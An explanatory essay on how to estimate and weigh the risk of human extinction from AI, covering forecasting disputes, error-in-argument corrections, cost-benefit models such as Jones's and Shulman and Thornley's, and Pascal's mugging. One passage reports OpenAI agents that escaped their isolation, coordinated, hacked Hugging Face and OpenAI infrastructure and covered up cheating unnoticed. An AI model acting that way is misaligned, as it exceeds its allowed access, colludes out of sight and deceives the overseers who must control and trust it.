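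They also suspect that estimates of extinction risk mostly reflect prior beliefs, since little evidence bears on the question and few participants in the tournament changed their minds. That was less true by late 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #194* that after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on how fast AI is accelerating AI research, many people greatly changed their forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive. He thought some had changed them too much. Evidence can change people's estimates of the date, but it is harder to think of an observation, short of building superintelligence, that would settle whether it would kill everyone.

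Even if every premise about the numbers is true, it doesn't follow that the risk is small. A hiker who can't tell whether a mushroom is poisonous hasn't learned that it is safe to eat. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price points out that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and that people have to work with them anyway whenever doing nothing is just another option.

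His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals on its booster rockets, warned that the seals might fail in the cold. The managers had no large statistical trials to consult, and people inside NASA disagreed enormously about how safe the shuttle was. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the NASA engineers whom Richard Feynman questioned for the official inquiry put the risk at about 1 in 100. The managers couldn't wait for everyone to agree, because not deciding would have meant not launching. They launched, and seven people died. (The parallel is imperfect. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, as Price concedes, and postponing a launch costs much less than halting AI development.)

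Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that the risk is zero, but they say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase it. Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on the essay in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably. One might know from experience that a type of regulation backfires without knowing how likely extinction is. But anyone who calls a restriction unnecessary is judging that the danger it guards against is small or that something else will deal with it.

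This disagreement stems from another about who bears the burden of proof. Price borrows the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison between emergency rooms and criminal courts. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so much worse, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks AI risk resembles the emergency room, so anyone who wants to dismiss it must meet a very high standard. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict people's freedom, so they look for reasons that estimates might be too high and leave aside reasons that they might be too low.

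The duty to justify doesn't settle this dispute, because people can ask for a justification whether or not the technology is banned. A ban takes something from people who would have used it. Without a ban, companies may expose everybody to a danger that most people never agreed to. The duty does count in favour of starting with measures that place only a small burden on people. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a forecast needs less justification when the policy based on it has lower stakes.

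### Why AI differs from an alien invasion

If governments may act on a risk without a reliable probability, they have to judge it by what supports the claim that it is real. Otherwise they could justify acting on any fear, even by building defences against aliens. Price answers this worry by saying that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. But those probabilities are themselves in dispute, and anyone can claim an 80% chance of an alien attack.

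Unlike with an alien invasion, people can describe how AI might cause such a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki break a typical path to extinction into steps, without estimating any probability: a hazardous system has serious effects in the world, the harm spreads, people fail to stop it, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and it fails to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. Researchers have shown that AI systems can pursue a badly specified goal or misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, which supports the beginning of the path, but the end is still conjecture. People who know the steps can also see where to intervene. Nobody has a comparable account of an alien invasion, so nobody can say which policy would make one less likely.

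Some of the steps also have precedents. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) were supposed to work in isolation from one another. According to Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, they found a way to communicate and then hacked both Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, and OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it.

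Sceptics read this incident differently. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article by two longtime critics of environmental predictions of doom, accepts that the agents broke their instructions and covered up cheating. It finds little evidence that they were acting of their own volition, but adds that software doesn't need a will of its own to do terrible damage. The incident is good evidence that AI systems can coordinate in ways their makers didn't intend and that supervision can fail, but hardly any evidence that people would be unable to stop a much larger attack.

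Many experts are worried about AI, too. On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the risk. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explains that mathematicians can see for themselves how alarmingly fast AI is developing, which answers the suspicion that the fear is only industry hype. But their direct knowledge is of machines doing mathematics. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* reports that Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, thinks most of the companies' staff who predict doom know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* that people who warn of extinction may be sincere and still be wrong.

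People can easily describe a path from AI to human extinction, its first steps have already happened, and it worries many experts. These reasons are enough to justify investigating AI and not aliens, but they don't establish how likely extinction is, because a path that meets all three conditions can still be improbable.

### Weighing the arguments themselves

A person can also change their mind about AI risk without adopting anyone else's probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers described doing so in October 2026. In January 2025 he had recorded a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky that was never released. He recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that his main argument then was that an AI could not want to kill everyone unless it had wants, and he doubted that it had any.

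Gowers now calls this a layer-one argument, meaning one that occurs to people when they first think about a subject. Layer-two arguments are the usual replies, layer-three arguments are replies to those, and so on. He had often been annoyed by people who deny climate change with a layer-one argument whose answer anyone can find in seconds, and he realised he had been doing the same with AI. The usual reply to his argument is that power can be useful for almost any goal, and a layer-three answer is that not every capable system will seek power.

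Gowers also admits that he had avoided the subject because he was afraid of what it might require of him. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. He had a reason to want his earlier dismissal to be right, so it was weaker evidence than it looked. He may also have been swayed by the last thing he read, because he finished Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day and organised his thoughts around it. He doesn't claim to have reached their conclusion, however, and says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view. Learning that one's objection has a standard answer is a good reason to stop dismissing a risk, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

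Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried he should be. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save an expected eight million lives. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly ask what the 0.1% is based on.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose a more formal way of judging arguments. They want whoever makes a high-stakes decision about AI to write down the argument, the evidence for each claim, the simplifications in it and whatever they don't understand. They tried the method on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a decision-maker can still judge how well the theoretical arguments are supported when nobody can measure the danger directly. They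 have not yet tried out their tests of whether a decision-maker understands the case. Still, unlike a bare "10%", a written argument gives citizens something to examine and dispute, as Narayanan and Kapoor want.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some people are confident that AI will not cause extinction because they have an argument that it can't. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why such confidence can be misplaced. Suppose a report concludes that a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance. That is really the probability of the disaster if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", the overall probability is

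P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks that the disaster would have a 1% chance if it weren't. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

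A 1% chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Its estimate, reached in around 30 steps, was a chance below 2 in a billion per year that the collider would produce a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated risk.

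The safety case did have a flaw, which nobody noticed until the collider had been running for five years. The argument relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies through natural collisions of the same kind. But nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived, so survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this and found an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, which is why the probability of disaster if the argument is unsound, P(X|not A), matters as much as the probability that the argument is sound, P(A).

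Physicists sometimes give far lower figures. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake, but a mistake in one argument can matter much less when several independent arguments support the same conclusion. Mangano and a colleague had such arguments. Black holes should evaporate, and even if they didn't, the ones that nature makes would have destroyed old stars that still exist.

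Probabilities of exactly zero need the same correction. The podcast host Prakash Narayanan (not the critic of p(doom)) told Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, that his p(doom) by that year was "literally zero", because competition in a market will stop any one AI from running away with the future. Someone who was 95% sure of that argument, and gave doom a 5% chance if it failed, should put the risk at 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. (He also gives a 5% chance that people will have discarded every human body for silicon by 2050, so he evidently doesn't count that as doom.)

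For people who think extinction is nearly certain, the correction lowers the probability. If an argument makes extinction 99% likely, and a reader is 80% confident in the argument and would otherwise say 10%, the result is 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20, or about 81%. Less extreme figures change less. Ord and colleagues suggest that a small doubt about the argument might turn 10% into 10.001%. Before applying the formula to a forecaster's considered judgement, one should check whether that judgement already accounts for possible errors in reasoning. The superforecasters' 0.38% may already include such doubts, and the formula would then count them twice.

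The answer is still imprecise. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so somebody has to guess. In the one-in-a-million example, if the assumed risk when the argument fails is 0.1% instead of 1%, the answer falls from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 90,000.

### Ranges and averages

A person who can't defend a single figure can give a range, such as 0.1% to 20%. If they can say how likely each value in the range is, they can use the weighted average like any other probability. If they can't, they have what philosophers call an imprecise probability. They can still act on it if the act is worthwhile at every value in the range, because narrowing the range wouldn't change the decision. If the act is worthwhile only above 5%, they need more evidence or a rule for choosing that doesn't depend on probabilities.

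It therefore makes sense to start with the decision. A doctoral researcher who models AI risk explained in a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter that he first finds the level of risk at which a decision would change, since people care about p(doom) only as it relates to specific decisions. A single p(doom) may not be well defined until someone names the decision. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by assuming that nobody will try to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway in order to sell them.

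Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Preparing for pandemics is a good candidate because it helps whether a virus comes from nature or from somebody using AI. They cite a 2019 report that put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Englander was happy with such policies but asked that they also help if the risk is high. Measures that all make sense if the risk is 0.1% may be far too weak if it is 20%, so choosing only those measures means acting as if the low estimates were right.

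When several people disagree, the obvious way to combine their estimates is to average them, but the result depends heavily on the kind of average. Suppose that four people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their arithmetic mean is 15.3%. Forecasters often prefer the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so these four estimates become 1/999, 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Multiplying them gives 1/890,109, and the fourth root of that is about 1/31, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2%. One changed estimate can affect the two averages very differently:

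| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10%, 50% | 15.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 99% | 27.5% | 9.3% |

If the most sceptical person's estimate drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by four-fifths. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the others thought. The arithmetic mean is correct if exactly one of the four people has the right probability and each is equally likely to be that person. The geometric mean makes more sense if all four are estimating the same quantity and each is off by some random factor. Disagreement about AI looks more like the first case, since the tournament's follow-up study traced much of it to fundamentally different views of the world. Neither average can remove an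 error that all four share.

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculated a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, for a contest whose organisers had treated 7% to 35% as the plausible range. He argued that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. In the online discussion of the paper, he agreed with a critic that there was also a reasonable case for using simple means.

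The case for averaging the possible risks is strong when people can make a decision only once. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk of disaster is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The risk is probably 1%, but the overall chance of disaster is 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 50% = 5.9%. That is the figure to use unless someone can find out which risk is the real one before the decision has to be made.

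## How small a risk is worth paying to reduce?

Governments already limit dangers much smaller than a 1% chance of disaster. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) holds that a nuclear site should not expose anyone, on or off the site, to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in a radiation accident. ONR calls a chance below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable and generally doesn't press for improvements. Between those levels, it tolerates the risk if the operator can show that further safety measures would cost far too much for the good they would do. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) describes a tolerable risk as one that people live with for the sake of some benefit and that the operator has to keep under review.

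For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, ONR's upper limit is 1 in 100,000 per year and its objective is 1 in 10 million. Water Power Magazine lists criteria for other industries, ranging from an average of one death per thousand years for dam failures in Canada to one per million years for nuclear facilities in the United States. Britain's standards go back to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, asked in 1986 for published guidelines on tolerable risk because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", as quoted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

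Most estimates of extinction from AI are higher than these limits, if one spreads them evenly over the years they cover:

| Risk | Chance per year |
| --- | --- |
| Death of one person in a radiation accident, ONR's objective | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Radiation accident that kills 100 or more, ONR's upper limit | 1 in 100,000 |
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters' median (0.38% by 2100) | about 1 in 20,000 |
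| Death of one person in a radiation accident, ONR's upper limit | 1 in 10,000 |
| Extinction from AI, AI experts' median (3% by 2100) | about 1 in 2,600 |
| Extinction from AI, Hubinger (over 10% within a decade) | over 1 in 100 |

Even the superforecasters, the least worried people in the table, put the chance of extinction at about five times what ONR allows for an accident that kills 100 people. But a regulator could not simply apply ONR's limits to AI, because an AI system that worked against its operators would be more like a saboteur than a faulty valve. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails, but a saboteur plans and adapts in ways that such estimates can't capture, so ONR sets no numerical targets for sabotage.

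### One in a million

Gregory Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that people routinely guard against risks much smaller than 1 in 1,000 and think it prudent. He is replying to people who put the risk from AI at 1 in 1,000 and worry that they would be fools to work on it. A chance of one in a million sounds even easier to dismiss, and the Open University compares it to 30 seconds out of a year.

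Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airliners still have more than one engine, pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and before each flight they plan what to do if an engine fails during take-off. Lewis roughly estimates that buildings collapse about once per million building-years, yet people take thorough inspections seriously. People also vote in elections with over ten million voters, where the chance of casting the deciding vote may be below one in a million.

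He concludes that a risk of one in a million or more is not too small to consider, though reducing it may still not be worthwhile. He adds that the size of a risk depends on how many occasions are counted together. He estimates that someone who crosses a road without looking has roughly an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. A person who ignored every chance below 1 in 100,000 would therefore never look. If they crossed one road a day for 80 years, their chance of serious injury would be about one in five.

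Airlines, however, can learn from millions of flights a year which precautions work. Nobody has such a record for AI, so someone who accepts Lewis's argument still has to ask what they would have to give up for a precaution and how much it would lower the risk.

### The value of a statistical life

Governments compare money with a chance of death by using the value of a statistical life, the total people will pay for small reductions in risk that together save one life on average. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure isn't what anyone would pay to rescue a particular person or accept in exchange for certain death.

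In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley describe two ways to estimate the value of preventing one death. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of dying, or observe what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra workers demand for dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

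A precaution is worth its cost if

reduction in probability × loss > cost.

Dividing the cost by the loss gives the smallest reduction in probability that would justify the expense. If a disaster would kill all 330 million Americans and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is $3,300 trillion. Lowering the probability by one in a million is then worth $3.3 billion, or $10 per person. *Future-proofing*, DT Next's reprint of a 2025 New York Times article, gives an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in the previous year. If only American lives are counted, that spending breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 33 million.

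British nuclear operators have to pay more than this rule requires. The law excuses them from a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has no fixed formula for that, but for high risks it starts from evidence given to the Sizewell inquiry, which suggested a factor of ten. An operator might therefore have to spend $100 million to save one statistical life valued at $10 million. This makes sense when those who pay also create the danger, which is true of an AI company but not of taxpayers.

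### Jones and the lesson of Covid

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has applied this reasoning to AI in the most detail. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he compares AI with Covid, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid the disease. If the risk from AI is at least as large, he argues, a similar effort could be worthwhile.

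He doesn't press the analogy. The pandemic was fairly short, and he grants that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. (In 2020, he and two colleagues calculated that Americans would be willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a mortality rate of 0.44%.) Willingness to pay also depends on whether people can protect themselves. Much of what people gave up for Covid, for example by staying at home, lowered their own chance of dying, whereas nobody can avoid extinction alone, so spending on AI risk would have to be a joint effort.

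Jones's model assumes that people will develop AI, and leaves it to a separate model to ask what risks are worth accepting for the sake of growth. A typical person has an income y and divides it between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. At the end of a period, which he sets at ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

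u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings now, V is the value of the life that follows if humanity survives, and β is a discount for having to wait. It pays to spend more until the last dollar would bring as much satisfaction through consumption as through a better chance of survival. At that point

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

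where s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption, and since $10 million is about 180 times the average American's consumption of $56,000, Jones uses 180.

He then inserts numbers that he considers low. A 1% rise in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size, and the risk is 1%. So

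s/(1 − s) = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

and s is also about 1.8%. Only the figure for the value of life comes from data.

Jones's full model also needs an assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that portion. The table shows the best share of GDP to spend each year until the danger has passed, first for the baseline and then with one assumption changed at a time.

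| Assumption | Best share of GDP per year |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |

All of these figures leave out future generations. If people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the baseline would rise to 29.5%.

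Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the rest. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar would do too little good, either because the risk is very small or because spending hardly reduces it. With the other inputs at their baseline values, this happens if the risk is 0.1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

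The choice of risk therefore matters a great deal. Jones considers 1% conservative, and it is well below the 5% median of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, though they answered a broader question. Their answers also varied widely, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 0.05% per decade, and at that risk optimal spending in Jones's baseline model is zero.

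### Checking the result

Jones's baseline spending of 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years fails the break-even rule. It costs about $134,000 per person, using his figure of $85,000 for GDP per person, and in the model it lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000 per person, so the cost is about four times the benefit.

The mismatch seems to come from the units. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in years of consumption, which makes a life look ten times more valuable relative to the spending than it is. The same applies to the 1.8%, which is correct for spending within a single year but falls to about 0.18% a year if people spread the effort over ten years.

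With consistent units, the best choice in the baseline is to spend nothing. Spending a full year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, a reduction worth only $25,000. Smaller sums would also cost more than the reduction in risk is worth. The average of 8%, which Gilson (2026) repeated in an interview with Jones, must be too high as well, though only a new simulation could show by how much.

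Large spending can still be justified, but only if the risk is higher or the projects are more effective than Jones assumes. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs $8,500 per person and breaks even if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by 0.085 percentage points. If money is as effective as in Jones's baseline, the spending achieves that reduction once the risk over the decade is about 2.5%, or somewhat more after discounting. Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, should therefore support spending 1% of GDP even at that level of effectiveness. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should support it only if there are projects at least two and a half times as effective.

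### The interests of people now alive

In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, the jurist Richard Posner had made a cost-benefit case for preventing extinction using a much lower value for each life. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which estimates the economic damage of AI disasters, reports that his method values a life at $50,000. At that value, the lives of about eight billion people are worth $400 trillion, and reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is still worth $400 million. The playbook averages the $400 trillion with a second estimate, the total wealth of the world, on the grounds that extinction would make all of it worthless. The second method is harder to defend because it counts the value of people's property but not of their lives.

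Shulman and Thornley deliberately argue from the interests of people alive today. Many people who care about distant generations hold that the loss of everyone who might ever live would be overwhelming. But a government that acted on this view would have to impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. American agencies, by contrast, have had to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations since the 1980s, so doing the same for catastrophes would only extend a familiar practice.

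They consider a ten-year package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, at a cost of less than $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, such a catastrophe would kill an American with a probability of at least 5/9. The package would then save about 181,500 American lives on average:

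0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500 (they round the reduction in each person's risk down to 0.055 percentage points).

At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefits lie in the future, Shulman and Thornley discount them by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would be worth its cost even if only their benefits were counted. With less cautious assumptions (a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

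Shulman and Thornley support the crucial 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk with a thought experiment. Given a huge number of imagined worlds that match our evidence about this one, they judge it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This is an informed guess about the whole package, and by their own breakdown nearly all the money would go to pandemic protection, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The pandemic measures would be worthwhile even if they only prevented outbreaks like Covid, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion.

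Spending on AI has to pass the test separately. By Shulman and Thornley's most cautious figures, spending $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Ten years of well-funded research would plausibly achieve that, but it is much harder to believe that every further $10 billion would do the same, up to $300 billion a year (1% of American GDP).

### How much the money would buy

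The largest gap in these calculations is that nobody has measured how much spending lowers the risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who makes an AI company move computing power from its customers to safety research during the 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to surpassing the top experts. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received in that time. In the model, the chance of a permanent loss of control falls from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the risk starts higher.

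In Gan's model, one company's customers can cut a 25% risk by eleven percentage points by giving up the equivalent of about two months of service. In Jones's baseline, the whole country spends more than a year and a half's GDP to cut the risk by a third of a percentage point. Part of the difference comes from the starting risk, but most of it comes from what each economist assumed about how well safety research works. Gan says the results describe a scenario based on judgements about risk, not estimated probabilities. In Jones's model, extra spending can only lower the risk, but in practice it could also raise it, because safety research sometimes makes AI more capable.

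Useful projects may also run out. In an example with made-up numbers, Shulman and Thornley suppose a 10% chance that an engineered virus escapes and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and better monitoring would halve the second. Whichever measure comes first removes half a percentage point, but the other then removes only a quarter of a point. According to DT Next, Jones doesn't detail how anyone would spend $300 billion a year, about three thousand times what the world was spending. He told Gilson he couldn't name the exact number, but "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim is safer than any percentage of GDP, because current spending could grow tenfold and still be only about $1 billion a year.

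*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work such as Jones's assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm humans, without considering its incentives to help or harm them. If cooperating with humans sometimes served its goals better, the risk would be lower, leaving less for spending to reduce.

### Whether small risks scale up

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from risks of around 1 in 10,000, and that value may not hold for larger risks. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the average American earns in a year. For a 50% risk, the same calculation gives $5 million, which is more than most people have. Jones partly allows for this, because in his model giving up another dollar reduces well-being more as consumption falls.

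The death of everyone may also be worse than the same number of separate deaths. When one person dies, their children, friends and unfinished work usually survive, but extinction would take those too. Someone who thinks this makes each death worse should pay more than the sums above suggest. Separately, some government bodies have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than from accidents because cancer deaths tend to be more unpleasant, and Shulman and Thornley would raise the value for deaths in a nuclear winter or a pandemic for the same reason.

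The method works even less well for disempowerment. If humans permanently lost control of their future but went on living in comfort, they would lose no statistical lives, so the calculated damage would be zero. Economists can't infer from wages for dangerous jobs what people would pay to keep control, so someone who thinks disempowerment is much more likely than extinction has to value it some other way, for instance by asking people directly.

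### Why a greater danger may weaken the incentive

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that people may spend less on preventing extinction as they come to think it more likely, because people who doubt that there will be a future care less about investing in it.

People prefer to enjoy things sooner partly because they might die first. Suppose a selfish person has a probability m of dying from ordinary causes each year, and humanity has a probability M of going extinct each year. Because the person would lose future benefits either way, a benefit one year away is worth only (1 − m)(1 − M) times as much to them as the same benefit now.

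If a person cares equally about their descendants and the family stays the same size, the ordinary risk m drops out, because children replace those who die and can enjoy the benefit instead. The factor 1 − M remains, because having children doesn't protect a family against extinction. At an extinction risk of 1% a year, such a family values a benefit 30 years away at 74% of its present worth (0.99^30). At 5% a year, the figure is 21%. A long-term project that is worthwhile at the lower risk may not be worthwhile at the higher one, and Growiec and Prettner think this includes projects to prevent extinction.

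They allow one exception. People who believe that a measure will lower the risk can approve it and also become more patient, since they now expect a longer future. This exception is large, because hardly anyone would pay for prevention without believing that it had some chance of working. Jones's typical person believes that spending works and so spends more when the danger is greater.

The paradox is clearer when there is more than one danger. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within 20 years has little reason to pay for an asteroid defence that will be ready in 40. Other existential risks likewise reduce the value of making AI safer, and Jones notes that his model could include them through the discount β. If there were a 20% chance that something else would end humanity anyway, removing the risk from AI would be worth about 20% less.

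Growiec and Prettner derive their result from theory and offer no evidence that people who fear extinction actually save or invest less. To isolate the effect, they also leave out every other reason for impatience, some of which may matter more. They cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of about 33% a year, though estimates varied widely. For people that impatient, another percentage point would hardly matter. Economists who model whole economies usually assume a rate of about 5%, and adding a percentage point to that lowers the value of a benefit 30 years away by about a quarter. Growiec and Prettner speculate that people will accept the sacrifices prevention requires only if someone convinces them that a particular measure, such as a pause in developing dangerous capabilities, would lower the risk in the coming years.

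## Do enormous stakes make a tiny probability decisive?

Jones's recommended spending nearly doubled when he counted one future generation as well as the present one. If we count every generation that might ever live, the potential loss is so large that even a tiny chance of preventing it can seem to justify almost any sacrifice. People have used similar reasoning to argue for belief in God for more than three centuries, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is a mistake.

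### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that people should bet on God even if they doubt that God exists. A believer gains an eternity in heaven if God exists and gives up only some worldly pleasures if not. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so believing has a higher expected value than any finite good, whether the chance that God exists is one in ten or one in a trillion.

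The usual reply is that the same reasoning supports believing in any god. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, mentions a "Professor God" who places only atheists in heaven. If each of these gods has some chance of existing, belief and disbelief both have infinite expected value, and the wager gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

Yudkowsky then describes a threat with finite stakes, which this reply doesn't answer as easily. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. 3^^3 is 3 to the 27th power, or about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high. 3^^^^3 is far larger still. People usually give less credence to a more complicated claim, but 3^^^^3 takes only six symbols to write, so the stranger can multiply his victims without making his story much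 more complicated. Yudkowsky expected a person to dismiss the threat, but he worried that an AI built to calculate expected values strictly might pay. He had no solution, though he wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

One reader objected that the stranger might be just as likely to kill the people because someone had paid him. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, but a third doubted that this holds for someone who makes an outrageous claim to get money. The objection works only if the chance that paying causes the deaths exactly cancels the chance that paying prevents them, because with so many lives at stake, even a tiny difference would decide the matter.

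Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, puts numbers on the problem. His mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will use magic the next day to give him extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), and the money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days, so the expected gain is

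10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 happy days.

Pascal maximises expected value and thinks 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000. He cannot find a mistake in the calculation, so he gives up his wallet.

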